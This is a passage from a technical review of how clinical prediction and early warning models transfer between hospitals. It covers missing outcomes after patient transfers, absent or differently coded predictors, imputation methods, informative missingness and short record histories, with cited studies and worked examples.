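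Six versions of the model, which differed in how they graded severity and in which random draw came first each day, gave death rates between 6.77% and 6.91%. Among patients with the mildest injuries, most who left were under 55, while many who stayed were over 74 and much more likely to die. Separating older from younger patients in this group gave a final estimate of 6.78%, which implies a death rate of about 3.6% among the patients who left. This is lower than the overall rate partly because a patient who leaves on the tenth day has already survived the first nine.

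The assumption of equal risk is hard to test because the outcomes are missing. Mirkes and colleagues checked it on patients who had moved into the network, rather than out of it, more than a day after their injury. Of these patients, 3.10% died, while the six versions predicted death rates between 3.60% and 4.68%. The error has little effect on results for the whole registry, because only about one patient in nine had an unknown outcome.

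The method would probably fail at a small hospital without intensive care, and the error would be in the other direction. Many patients left the trauma network for rehabilitation or care of the elderly, often when they were improving. Patients leave a small hospital for intensive care because they are getting worse, so they face higher risks than patients who looked equally ill on arrival and stayed. If 10 of the 40 transferred patients in the earlier example died, the true death rate would be 2.0%. Excluding the transferred patients would give 1.04% and assuming that they survived would give 1.0%, both below the true rate. Using each patient's condition at the time of transfer would help in principle, but almost no patients that ill stay at the small hospital for comparison.

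Some studies of warning scores assume that patients who left hospital early survived, while others exclude them. *Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) Identifies Critical Illness among Ward Patients*, a study at Uganda's national referral hospital, assumed that everyone discharged within seven days survived to day seven. *Early Warning Scores Generated in Developed Healthcare Settings Are Not Sufficient* (Wheeler, Price and colleagues, 2013) excluded 29 patients who left a Malawian hospital within three days, because some might have died at home. Of the 302 patients it kept, 16.9% died within three days. The rate would have been 15.4% if the study had included the 29 and all of them had survived.

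### Outcomes that a small hospital can record

The simplest remedy is to count a transfer to another acute hospital as an event, along with death on the ward. *Validation of Early Warning Scores at Two Long-Term Acute Care Hospitals (2019)* did this for patients in Illinois who needed weeks of hospital care. Of 12,497 admissions, 3,550 (28%) ended in transfer or death. Only 8% of patients died in the hospital, so about seven in ten of these events must have been transfers. The AUROC was 0.66 for NEWS2, the revised version of NEWS, and 0.65 for MEWS. These modest results may be due as much to the patients, who stayed a median of 27 days, as to the outcome.

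Transfer to another hospital is an imperfect measure of deterioration because hospitals transfer patients for many reasons. A doctor may send a stable patient away for a heart procedure and keep a dying one because the regional unit is full, the road is closed or the family wants the patient near home. Doctors an hour's drive from the nearest unit may send patients earlier, and in better condition, than doctors ten minutes away. A model trained on transfers therefore learns local transfer habits as well as signs of illness. Once the model is in use, its alerts may also prompt transfers that then count as correct predictions. At a small hospital with 40 transfers a year, a nurse or doctor could remove some of this noise by reading every transfer letter and marking which patients left because they were getting worse.

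Linking records between hospitals would show what happened to each patient after a transfer, but it requires a shared patient identifier, legal permission and the cooperation of every receiving hospital. The trauma registry already merged the records of patients who moved between its own hospitals, but 19,289 outcomes were still missing. The registry had recently gained a link to the national death register, which supplies dates of death in many cases but does not show whether a survivor needed intensive care.

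Death within a fixed time, wherever it occurs, means the same thing at every hospital, but recording it requires following patients after discharge. Nabayigga, Kellett and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of acutely ill medical patients for up to 60days*, compared deaths within 7, 30 and 60 days among 195 patients at a Ugandan hospital and 588 in Denmark who had similar NEWS values on admission. At Kitovu Hospital in Uganda, Namujwiga, Nakitende and colleagues (2019), in *Prognostic performance of ECG abnormalities compared to vital signs*, recorded that 5.5% of 1,361 patients died in the hospital. They then tried to reach patients or relatives by mobile phone 30 days after discharge, but obtained an outcome for only 43% of the 1,361, of whom 20.9% had died. The true rate was probably lower, because the patients they could not trace had been slightly less ill on admission. If all the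 untraced patients had survived, it would have been about 9%.

Deaths are also rarer than deterioration. In the example of 1,000 admissions, 50 patients deteriorated and 20 of them died, so collecting 100 events would take 5,000 admissions if the outcome were death and 2,000 if it were deterioration. Using death as the outcome counts the 30 patients who became dangerously ill but survived as having had no event, although they are the patients an early alert is most likely to help.

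A fourth option is to predict the need for a treatment instead of a transfer to a particular place. Gyimah, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Early Machine Learning-Based Identification of Hospitalized Patients at Low Risk*, tested a model from the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota that uses data from the first six hours in hospital to predict whether a patient with pneumonia will die there or need high-flow oxygen or a ventilator. AUROC was 0.689 at a hospital in Boston, compared with 0.713 at the Mayo Clinic. Calibration was poor. Among patients with a predicted risk of 40%, the actual risk was closer to 70%, and the researchers had to recalibrate the model. They note that hospitals differ in the kinds of breathing support they prefer, so this outcome also depends partly on local habit. A small hospital can use this outcome only if it has the equipment. Otherwise patients start the treatment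 somewhere else, and the event again goes unrecorded.

### Warning scores at hospitals without a unit

Kitovu Hospital is the clearest case of a hospital without intensive care where researchers have tested warning scores. Namujwiga and colleagues report that it has 220 beds and no intensive care unit, but can ventilate patients. *Validation of the VitalPAC™ Early Warning Score (ViEWS)* (Opio, Nansubuga and Kellett, 2013) tested ViEWS, the score on which NEWS is based, on 844 acutely ill medical patients there. *Performance of TOTAL, in medical patients attending a resource-poor hospital* (Opio, Nansubuga and colleagues, 2013) tested TOTAL, a simpler score that Wheeler and colleagues had devised in Malawi, on 849 patients. These were probably mostly the same people. TOTAL gives points for fast breathing, low oxygen, low temperature, reduced alertness and being unable to stand or walk without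 help.

| Hospital | Intensive care unit | Score | Outcome | AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitovu, Uganda | None | ViEWS | Death within 24 hours | 0.886 (0.825 to 0.947) |
| Kitovu, Uganda | None | ViEWS plus inability to walk | Death within 24 hours | 0.919 (0.865 to 0.972) |
| Kitovu, Uganda | None | TOTAL | Death within 24 hours | 0.851 (0.786 to 0.916) |
| Nenagh, Ireland | Uncertain | TOTAL | Death within 24 hours | 0.847 (0.771 to 0.922) |
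| Blantyre, Malawi | Uncertain | MEWS | Death within 3 days | 0.59 (0.51 to 0.68) |
| Blantyre, Malawi | Uncertain | TOTAL | Death within 3 days | 0.78 (0.71 to 0.85) |

ViEWS ranked patients at Kitovu as well as it had in the hospitals where it was developed, where its AUROC was 0.88. It probably helped that the score uses vital signs and not age, since Namujwiga and colleagues found no relationship between age and death at Kitovu. Patients who died in Malawi were also no older than survivors, so a model that gives age a large weight could do worse in such hospitals. Not all simple scores do well in these settings. MEWS performed poorly in Malawi, though the longer prediction period also made the task harder there. TOTAL's figure in Malawi comes from the patients used to develop it, so the tests at Kitovu and Nenagh are better evidence for that score.

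It is unclear whether Nenagh, a small rural hospital, had an intensive care unit. *Nenagh Hospital 5.09.2013* (2013), by Ireland's health inspectorate, HIQA, describes it as a "Model 2" hospital, a category for non-complex care, but HIQA lists an intensive care unit at another Model 2 hospital with 117 beds. It is also unclear whether the two critical access hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had intensive care, and that study predicted sepsis, not deterioration. *Diagnoses and critical care outcomes in a rural Tanzanian high dependency unit* tested warning scores in 491 patients, but all of them were already in a unit for the very ill, and 37% died in the hospital.

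There is much less evidence for hospitals without intensive care than for hospitals in general. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, a 2020 review, covered 84 validation studies of 22 scores. *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compared scores across 1.5 million hospital stays, with death and intensive care transfer as the outcomes. For hospitals that clearly have no unit, the AUROCs come from fewer than a thousand patients at one Ugandan hospital, Kitovu. Comparable tests from rural North America, Japan and Korea are hard to find. The Kitovu tests also used scores that a nurse can add up by hand and measured only early death, so they don't show whether a model like eCARTv5 or HAVEN could alert staff in time that a patient needs an ambulance.

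## Missing vital signs, laboratory tests and medication records

A nurse can calculate ViEWS or TOTAL from a handful of bedside measurements. Models such as eCARTv5 and the Epic sepsis model need many more inputs from the electronic record, and a small or specialist hospital often can't supply them all. A predictor may be missing from the record entirely because nurses chart on paper, the ward has no monitors or the pharmacy keeps drug records in another system. The hospital may also record a predictor for fewer patients, or less often, than the development hospital did. Or it may store the data in a unit or under a code that the model can't process, though a technician can correct a wrong code.

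### Predictors that a hospital never records

Maestre-Muñiz, Arias and Lucendo (2022), in *Predicting In-Hospital Mortality in Severe COVID-19*, collected 71 published models and tried to test them on 444 patients at Tomelloso General Hospital, which serves an older, rural population in central Spain. They could test only 25, partly because the hospital lacked variables that some of the others needed and partly because they could obtain formulas for only 32 of the 71. If all 25 were among those 32, missing variables alone ruled out seven models, and most of the 39 without a formula would have been hard to test even with complete records.

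Missing data also reduced the number of patients available for the tests that did go ahead. Between 84 and 444 patients had every input a given model needed. The model with the highest AUROC (0.81) had only 84 usable patients, with a confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.90. Across the 25 models, AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.81, well below what their developers had reported.

Smaller hospitals tend to have more gaps in their records. *Validity of Routinely Collected Swedish Data*, a study of a database of bowel operations, found that academic hospitals and those with more than 350 beds had more complete records across 11 selected variables. Non-academic hospitals and those with fewer than 350 beds more often lacked a figure for blood loss during the operation.

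### Predictors that a hospital records less often

Wickstrøm, Vitelli and colleagues (2021), in *Regional performance variation in external validation of four prediction models*, tested four COVID-19 models at Oslo University Hospital and at two London hospitals. One of them, the Xie model, predicts death from age, oxygen saturation, lymphocyte count and lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged tissue releases into the blood. LDH was missing for 12% of patients in Oslo and 88% in London. The researchers estimated each missing value from the patients whose other values were most similar.

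| Model | Inputs often missing in London | AUROC in Oslo | AUROC in London | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie (death) | LDH (88%), oxygen saturation (33%) | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Allenbach (death or intensive care) | WHO severity grade (34%) | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Zhang (death) | None above 5% | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Zhang (death or severe illness) | None above 5% | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

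The Xie model had by far the most missing data in London, but it was still the best of the four models there. It lost no more accuracy than the two Zhang models, whose inputs were almost complete, so most of the difference in accuracy between the cities probably comes from the patients rather than the missing data. The Xie model might still have scored higher than 0.79 if London doctors had ordered LDH tests for every patient.

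Missing LDH results could have affected the accuracy of the predicted risks more than the ranking of patients by risk. Among the 157 London patients who had the test, the median was 349 units per litre in milder cases and 532 in severe ones, compared with 237 and 329 in Oslo. London's patients were sicker overall, but doctors there may also have reserved the test for the sickest. If so, the LDH values estimated from these 157 patients for the untested ones were too high.

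Staff who add up a score by hand usually count a missing value as normal. *Validity and effectiveness of paediatric early warning systems* describes a British study of 1,000 children in which 56% of records lacked at least one component of the score, and the researchers counted every missing value as normal. The score's AUROC was 0.88, though only 16 children had an event. Counting missing values as normal is reasonable if nurses skip a measurement when a child looks well, but dangerous if they skip it because the ward is short of staff or equipment.

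### Different codes, units and instruments

A mismatch in units can cause large errors. A normal creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is about 1 milligram per decilitre, or 88 micromoles per litre. A model that expects the first unit would process a healthy patient's 88 as if it indicated kidney failure. Staff are likely to notice an error this large, but differences in coding are easier to miss.

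Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, studied acute kidney injury at six US health systems that had all converted their records to the same standard format. The development data, from one system, contained 38,920 variables, of which only 1,933 also existed at the other five. Even in the shared format, hospitals used different codes for some of the same measurements. Blood glucose, for example, had one code for a laboratory test and another for an automated test strip, and each mattered at different sites.

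The model predicted moderate or severe kidney injury within 48 hours. Its AUROC was 0.81 on later patients from the development system and between 0.68 and 0.80 at the other five systems. Refitting it on local data improved performance, and at one site the AUROC for kidney injury of any severity rose from 0.71 to 0.83. The refitted models could use local codes as well as local weights, so these results don't show how much of the drop in performance came from coding.

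Song and colleagues also devised a measure of how differently the model's most important predictors are distributed at two hospitals. It rises sharply when an important predictor is missing. When the measure included the top 13 predictors, its correlation with the loss of AUROC was 0.95, and each 0.1 increase in the measure was associated with a further loss of about 0.034. That correlation is based on only five sites, although it was also above 0.9 for 16 of 18 other models. A hospital could use the measure before running the model because calculating it doesn't require outcome data.

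Hospitals may measure the same thing differently even when their codes match. One ward may count breaths for a full minute while another estimates the rate at a glance, and two manufacturers' tests may give different results for the same blood sample. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) examined such differences with mathematics and simulated patients. In a conference abstract on this work, the researchers conclude that these differences can have a large effect on a model's performance at a new hospital.

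If a thermometer reads 0.3 degrees low for every patient, the effect on a logistic regression model is the same as a wrong intercept, so the predicted risks are off but the ranking of patients is unaffected. Random error makes both the predicted risks and the ranking worse. For a model with one predictor, the calibration slope falls to about v / (v + e), where v is the variance of the predictor among patients and e is the variance of the extra error. If the error's standard deviation is half the predictor's, the slope is about 1 / 1.25, or 0.8, which means the predictions are too extreme.

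### What a running model does with a gap

Most models can't calculate a risk until every input has a value, so the software needs a rule for gaps.

| Method | What the software does | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | Fills in the average from the development hospital | The patient is average, and the average is right for the new hospital |
| Regression imputation | Estimates the missing value from the patient's other values | The predictors are related to one another as they were at the development hospital |
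| Missing-value indicator | Adds a separate weight when the value is absent | Values are missing for the same reasons at both hospitals |
| Built-in handling in tree models | Sends the patient down a branch chosen during training | Values are missing for the same reasons at both hospitals |
| Reduced model | Uses a version of the model without the predictor | Among patients who look alike on the other predictors, the missing one is distributed as it was at the development hospital |

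If a hospital never records a predictor, mean imputation gives every patient the same value for it. The predictor then no longer affects how patients are ranked, but the other weights stay the same, which is a problem when predictors are correlated. Suppose two predictors each have a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 0.5, and their correlation is 0.75. When the first is missing, the second should have a weight of about 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.875, because it also carries information about the first. Mean imputation leaves its weight at 0.5, so the predicted risks are too close together. Regression imputation estimates the first predictor as 0.75 times the second, which raises the second's total weight to about 0.875.

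Multiple imputation, the method that medical statisticians usually recommend, creates several copies of the data with different plausible values and combines the results. It is hard to use at the bedside because it generally needs the data used to develop the model as well as the model itself. Regression imputation needs only a stored equation. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods in 864 simulated settings. Regression imputation often did at least as well as multiple imputation, provided that the imputation equation left out the outcome, but it performed poorly when the equation included it.

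Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, simulated 600 scenarios with 100,000 patients for development and 100,000 for testing. They conclude that if a model will be used on patients with missing values, developers should build, test and run it with the same imputation method. Other combinations of methods worsened calibration or gave a misleading estimate of performance. When the reasons for missing values changed between the development and test data, re-estimating the imputation equations on the test data reduced the error but did not remove it.

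According to *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, most studies that mentioned missing data left out patients with incomplete records. Their AUROCs therefore measure how well a score works in patients with complete records, who may be a minority at a small hospital.

Many tree models need no imputation. During training, common gradient boosting software sets a default direction at each branching point for patients whose value is missing, choosing the direction that gives the smallest error. If no patient in the development data lacked the value, the software has no basis for that choice. The model still produces a score, and the nurse cannot tell from the score that an input was missing.

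Some simpler models instead give no estimate when a required input is unavailable, which is inconvenient but alerts the doctor to the missing information. *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models* reports that a widely used breast cancer model could not produce an estimate for about a quarter of the patients in one group because it requires certain inputs. The machine-learning models produced estimates for all of these patients, but the best single model was less accurate for them.

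A reduced model, which leaves out the missing predictors, avoids imputation. Developers would need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, models to cover every combination of gaps in 10 predictors, but a hospital that permanently lacks one predictor needs only one model. The loss of accuracy can be small. Song and colleagues rebuilt their kidney model without creatinine or urea, the two standard blood tests of kidney function. For kidney injury of any severity, the AUROC on later patients from the same health system was 0.75, compared with 0.76 for the full model. The drop was probably small because the other inputs contained much of the same information.

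A reduced model, which leaves out a predictor such as lactate, assumes that raised lactate is equally common among otherwise similar patients at the development hospital and at the hospital using the model. Suppose that patients with a certain set of vital signs have a 40% risk if their lactate is raised and a 10% risk if it isn't. At the development hospital, 30% of them have raised lactate, so a model without lactate gives them all a risk of 19%. At a small hospital where only 10% of such patients have raised lactate, their average risk is 13%. The small hospital can't detect the difference from its own predictors because it doesn't measure lactate.

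Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Transfer Learning with Structurally Missing Covariates*, tackle this problem for cardiac arrest outside hospital. They used a North American registry of 9,755 patients to predict who would leave hospital with good brain function. The registry included ambulance response time, adrenaline dose and blood acidity, none of which were available in the registries from Singapore, Japan and Korea. Only 3% to 4% of patients in the Asian registries had good outcomes, compared with 19% in the North American registry.

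Their method considers every pattern the missing variables could follow within a set distance of the American one, and chooses the predictions that do best in the worst case. In all three Asian registries, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was at least 45% smaller than with the best alternative method. The method needs no outcome data from the new site, which would suit a small hospital. However, it assumes that patients with identical values on all predictors, including the missing ones, have the same chance of a good outcome everywhere, and a site that lacks some of those predictors can't check this.

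### Informative missingness

A blood test result appears in the record because someone ordered the test. *Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity* examines 24,359 hospital stays, split into patients with many other illnesses and patients with few. In both groups, patients who later died, had a cardiac arrest or went unexpectedly to intensive care had fewer missing laboratory values. The researchers attribute this to doctors testing more often when they suspected deterioration. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2026) reports a similar pattern in intensive care, where patients who were monitored more frequently were more likely to die.

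A model can use this pattern to improve its predictions at the development hospital. Suppose the model adds 1.5 to a patient's log-odds of sepsis when lactate is ordered, whatever the result. A patient with a true risk of 20%, or odds of 0.25, arrives at a hospital that never orders lactate, though doctors at the development hospital would have ordered it for her. Without the 1.5, her predicted odds are lower by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5, which gives odds of 0.056 and a predicted risk of 5.3%. If the alert threshold is 10%, the model would not trigger an alert for her.

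At a hospital that tests everyone on arrival, the model instead overestimates risk. A patient whom doctors at the development hospital would not have tested, and whose true risk is 5.3%, gets a predicted risk of 20%.

Changing the model's constant can't correct either error. At the hospital that never orders lactate, the prediction is too low only for the patients whom the development hospital would have tested. Adding 1.5 to the constant would make the predictions too high for the rest. The model also ranks patients less accurately, because the sickest patients lose the points that separated them from the others.

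In simulations by Sisk and colleagues, when the chance of a missing value depended on the outcome, a model with a missing-value indicator did better than one with complete data, because knowing that a value was missing helped predict the outcome. But when the same model later received complete data, its predicted risks were wrong on average. Sisk and colleagues consider it generally dubious to assume that values will go missing for the same reasons everywhere, since measurement practices vary between hospitals and over time. Another simulation, *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*, modelled falls among older adults and found no overall benefit from indicators.

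How long ago a measurement was taken matters, as well as whether it was taken at all. Liang and colleagues replace a missing value with a weighted average of the patient's last value and the overall average, giving the last value less weight as it gets older. This works well when long gaps between measurements mean that staff were not worried. On a ward where nurses take vital signs every eight hours, the formula would pull a sick patient's estimated values towards the average just because the next round was not yet due.

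One possible remedy is to model the decision to measure along with the outcome. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) proposes a neural network that does this and reports that it transfers better where measuring habits are likely to change. The network still has to learn those habits from training data, and a hospital that has never used a test has no such data for that test.

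Some gaps are purely clerical. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) gives the example of a regional healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. A blank could mean that a person was unvaccinated or that nobody had recorded the vaccination. If clerks began to record vaccinations more carefully, the data would change even though the patients had not. The paper shows that when the record distinguishes "no" from "not recorded", only the mix of inputs changes, and an existing flexible model can in principle remain correct. When the two look the same, the model needs adjusting. This reasoning applies to clerical gaps but not to the lactate example, where the record clearly shows that no test was done and the reason for not testing has changed.

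### Medication records

Drug records show what treatment a patient received and indicate what the doctor was thinking. The first Epic sepsis model included antibiotic orders as an input. These orders predict sepsis well because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect a serious infection. But an alert that depends on the order arrives after the doctor has begun to act, so using the orders improves the model's measured accuracy more than it helps the patient.

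The signal also depends on how a hospital records its prescriptions. If a nurse at a small hospital gives the first dose from a ward cupboard and the pharmacy enters it the next morning, the model receives the order hours late. If the drug records are in a separate system, the model never receives the order. The hospital's measured AUROC would then probably be lower, but doctors would miss little useful warning, because the lost AUROC points came from orders that reflected what they already suspected.

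Drug data seem to add little to predictions of death in intensive care. Murray, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Mortality Prediction in Critically Ill Adults With Medication Data*, used a score for the complexity of a patient's drug treatment. They trained and tested their models on 991 patients at the University of North Carolina.

| Predictors in the regression model | AUROC for death in hospital |
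|---|---|
| APACHE II (a score of illness severity) | 0.72 |
| SOFA | 0.81 |
| SOFA, APACHE II and the drug score | 0.82 to 0.83 |
| All 27 variables, including the drug score | 0.86 |

The increase from 0.81 to 0.82 or 0.83 combines the effects of APACHE II and the drug score, so the drug score's share is smaller. The test group had about 200 patients, about 18 of whom died, and none of the differences between models was statistically significant. More complex machine-learning models, which also included the drug score, reached 0.82 to 0.85 and did no better than regression.

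It is also uncertain whether higher drug scores go with higher or lower mortality. Patients who died had higher scores on average (14.3 compared with 9.9), but in an earlier study by the same group, each additional point was associated with 6% lower mortality after adjustment for severity of illness. That result may partly reflect one hospital's treatment practices, which are a poor basis for a weight that other hospitals will use. A hospital that lacks drug records could reasonably choose a mortality model that doesn't need them.

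Drugs matter more for predicting other outcomes. Vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, was the second most important predictor in the kidney model of Song and colleagues, and it raised the odds of moderate or severe injury by about 1.8 times. Every health system in the study gave its patients vancomycin, but each recorded the injection with a different set of codes. Drug codes can specify anything from a general ingredient to a particular form and strength, and the code that the model used was absent at all five other sites.

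A laboratory test without a result shows up as a gap, but a drug without a matching code usually shows up as "not given", so the software cannot distinguish a missing code from a hospital where nobody received the drug. If a patient on vancomycin should have a predicted risk of 10%, the missing code lowers it to about 6%, and no error message appears. The simplest safeguard is to count how many patients the model records as receiving each important drug in a month and ask the pharmacist whether the number is plausible. A count of zero for a common antibiotic almost certainly means that the mapping has failed.

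The new hospital may also have its own codes for local products. The model can't process these codes and discards them, much as the SickKids model discarded most of the events from the adult hospital in Boston.

### Two tests with opposite results

The PICTURE model predicts deterioration on general wards from vital signs, laboratory values and other data in the electronic record. Its developers trained it at the University of Michigan and tested it at Hurley Medical Center, a large community hospital. *External Validation and Comparison of a General Ward Deterioration Index* (2023) reports on 11,083 stays at Hurley. The share of missing values differed between the two hospitals by more than five percentage points for 9 of the 52 inputs. The AUROC was 0.870 at Michigan and 0.875 at Hurley. The AUPRC, which the researchers adjusted because deterioration was rarer at Hurley, was 0.298 at Michigan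 and 0.339 at Hurley. PICTURE did better than the Epic Deterioration Index and NEWS at both hospitals.

Azam and Singh (2025) got very different results in *When Validation Fails*. They used 7,167 intensive care stays in MIMIC-III, a database from one Boston hospital, to train a model that estimates average blood pressure, then tested it on 1,060 patients from eICU, which covers many US hospitals. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in blood pressure that the model explains. An R² of 0 means the model is no better than predicting the average for every patient, and a negative value means it is worse.

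The researchers dropped six drug variables before training because the second database lacked them. Only 16 of the remaining 22 inputs were available in that database, so the researchers filled in each of the other six with its median from the first database. They also trained a version of the model that used only the 16 shared inputs.

| Version, systolic blood pressure | R² in MIMIC-III | R² in eICU | Typical error in MIMIC-III (mmHg) | Typical error in eICU (mmHg) |
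|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 inputs, gaps filled | 0.248 | −0.024 | 14.8 | 18.7 |
| 16 shared inputs | 0.214 | −0.115 | 15.3 | 17.3 |

Azam and Singh conclude that missing inputs were not the main barrier, because the version with shared inputs, which had no gaps, also failed. Changing the imputation method made little difference, as R² in eICU stayed between −0.024 and −0.004. This evidence supports their conclusion, but it doesn't show that the shared-input version did worse than the other one. Its R² was lower, but its typical error in eICU was smaller, at 17.3 mmHg instead of 18.7. That can happen only if blood pressure varied less among the patients in its test, so the two versions must have been tested on different groups of patients.

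Several other features of the study make the failure look more general than it is. The model explained only a quarter of the variation even at the hospital where it was developed. The researchers kept only the 1,060 of 5,000 eICU patients who had complete data, and these patients may not be typical of the rest. They also used MIMIC-III data to correct the predictions, so they did not test whether a correction fitted to data from the new hospitals would have worked.

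The measures of accuracy also differ. If every prediction is too high by the same amount, AUROC does not change but R² falls. For the version with 16 inputs, a constant error of about 8 mmHg would reduce an R² of 0.214 to zero, even if the model still ranked the patients just as well. PICTURE could have had a similar constant error at Hurley without any effect on its AUROC, and the published summary gives no calibration figures.

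The PICTURE result is more relevant for a hospital that wants to rank ward patients, and it is encouraging about moderate differences in how often staff record data. It doesn't cover a hospital that lacks an input completely. Michigan and Hurley are both large hospitals, and their shares of missing values were within five percentage points of each other for 43 of the 52 inputs. A 15-bed ward with paper charts and no laboratory at night would be a much harder test.

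## Short patient histories

Even a hospital that records every measurement during a patient's stay may have little information about earlier care. History length, or how far back a patient's record reaches, varies between hospitals. A cancer centre often first sees a patient on referral, so the record may be only a few days old. A small hospital that has changed its record system may have transferred only part of the old data. Most hospitals also lack records of some of the care their patients received elsewhere.

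Kar, Bessette and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling*, measured how much of patients' medical history is missing from hospital records. They linked the records of two hospital networks in Massachusetts to Medicare insurance claims, which cover treatment by any provider, for 284,011 patients aged 65 or over with cardiovascular conditions. An algorithm ranked the patients by how complete their hospital records were likely to be. The networks' own data contained 21% to 28% of the heart attacks, strokes and major bleeds in the combined data for the 80% of patients ranked lowest, and 55% to 66% for the top 20%.

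### How a missing diagnosis becomes an absent disease

Most models represent an earlier diagnosis as 1 if its code appears in the record and 0 if it doesn't. Hardin and Reps (2021) explain in *Evaluating the impact of covariate lookback times on performance* that a missing code can mean either that the patient never had the condition or that nobody recorded it in that database. The software treats the condition as absent in both cases, as it does with drugs that lack a matching code.

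Suppose a readmission model adds 0.3 to the log-odds for each earlier admission. A patient has had three admissions, all at other hospitals, and her true risk of readmission is 20%, or odds of 0.25. The model counts none of those admissions, so her predicted log-odds are 0.9 too low. Her predicted odds are 0.25 / e^0.9, or 0.102, which is a risk of 9.2%. If the hospital phones every discharged patient with a predicted risk above 15%, she gets no call. Raising the model's constant can't fix this, because it would raise every patient's predicted risk, including those whose earlier admissions were all counted.

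The same error can make a whole group of patients look healthier than it is. In the network that Kar and colleagues used for testing, hospital data showed a heart attack or stroke within a year in 7.5% of patients with less complete records and 12.0% of the others. Adding the claims raised these rates to 26.8% and 20.0%, so the patients with less complete records had the higher rate.

Kar and colleagues trained separate models for patients with more complete and less complete records, then tested both against the combined data. For heart attack and stroke, AUROC was 0.802 in the group with more complete records and 0.659 in the other. For death, it was 0.849 and 0.743. When they tested the weaker heart attack and stroke model against hospital data alone, its AUROC appeared to be 0.750. A hospital that checks a model only against its own records could therefore miss much of the drop in performance.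 The study doesn't isolate the effect of importing a model, because the less complete records affected training as well as testing, and the two groups probably differed in other ways.

### What older records add

Some researchers retrain a model for each of several look-back windows, the periods of patient history that the model can use, which shows how much information the older records contain. Hardin and Reps did this for people who had just started blood pressure drugs, using seven windows, four outcomes and five US databases. *Towards Interpretable End-Stage Renal Disease (ESRD) Prediction* (2024) compares windows of 6 to 30 months for predicting kidney failure from insurance claims.

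Other studies keep the model the same and shorten the histories it receives, which is closer to what happens when a hospital adopts a model trained elsewhere. Raviez, Wang and Delaney (*How Deep is the Signal?*, 2026) trained a model on full general practice records from London to predict colorectal cancer. They tested it on 1,008 people with the cancer and 9,582 without, all registered for at least 30 years, and hid records older than 2 years, then 4 years, and so on. They also removed the last year before diagnosis so that the model could not use tests ordered because doctors suspected cancer. Zeng, Kim and colleagues (*TrajOnco*, 2026) gave language models the records of 500 people with lung cancer and 500 without, and removed the older part of each record.

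| Outcome | Study | AUROC with shorter history | AUROC with longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Zeng and colleagues | 0.614 (average 0.5 years) | 0.789 (average 5.7 years) |
| Colorectal cancer | Raviez and colleagues | 0.551 (2 years) | 0.590 (18 years) |
| Kidney failure, logistic regression | *Towards Interpretable End-Stage Renal Disease (ESRD) Prediction* | 0.66 (6 months) | 0.72 (24 months) |
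| Diabetes | Hardin and Reps | 0.593 (14 days) | 0.631 (whole record) |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | Hardin and Reps | 0.631 (14 days) | 0.660 (2 years) |
| Stroke | Hardin and Reps | 0.767 (14 days) | 0.782 (1 year) |

Hardin and Reps's figures are the largest differences they found in any of the five databases, and most of the gain came within the first year. Longer records improved prediction for the two cancers. For colorectal cancer, about 80% of the gain came within 10 years and none after 18. AUROC was low throughout, partly because the researchers matched people with and without cancer by age and sex, two of the strongest predictors. For lung cancer, Zeng and colleagues limited the amount of text rather than the number of years, so patients with many recent visits lost more of their earlier records.

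Longer records did not always improve predictions. In the kidney failure study, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had its highest AUROC, 0.75, with 12 months of data and dropped to 0.68 with 30 months. *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* reports that using two or three years of Dutch general practice records instead of one made no relevant difference to predictions of a first major cardiovascular event. *Outcome-specific value of longitudinal clinical information and model complexity for dynamic prediction* supports using longer records to predict high blood pressure in people with type 2 diabetes, but finds that simpler information may be enough to predict coronary heart disease, kidney disease and eye disease in this group.

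Models that predict readmission seem to benefit from up to about a year of patient history. Mohammadi, Vahdat and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Data Requirement for Predicting Unplanned Hospital Readmissions*, predicted readmission within 30 days of hip or knee replacement in 7,174 patients. Accuracy improved with up to 12 months of coded data, such as diagnoses and test results, and then levelled off. With clinical notes, accuracy was best at three to six months of history. An orthopaedic hospital that first sees a patient shortly before the operation would lack most of this information. The study excluded patients without notes, who probably include many of those with the shortest histories.

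### Models that read long records

Newer models process a record as a sequence of coded events, up to a maximum number called the context length. In *Context Clues*, Wornow, Bedi and colleagues (2024) trained 16 models on the records of 2.5 million patients at an academic medical centre, with context lengths from 512 to 16,384 events, and tested them on 14 tasks, including predicting readmission, transfer to intensive care, abnormal laboratory results and new diagnoses. The best model had a context length of 16,384 events and a mean AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.777 for an earlier model limited to 512 events. The two models also differ in design, so context length may not explain the whole gain. With a third design, accuracy fell sharply beyond about 4,000 events.

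The same context length covers different spans of history for different patients. In the London data, 30 years of a typical patient's record came to about 1,200 events, whereas a patient with frequent recent appointments could fill a large context within a few years. A model limited to 512 events already leaves out the distant past of the sickest patients at its development hospital, so its performance may drop less at a hospital that has no record of that past.

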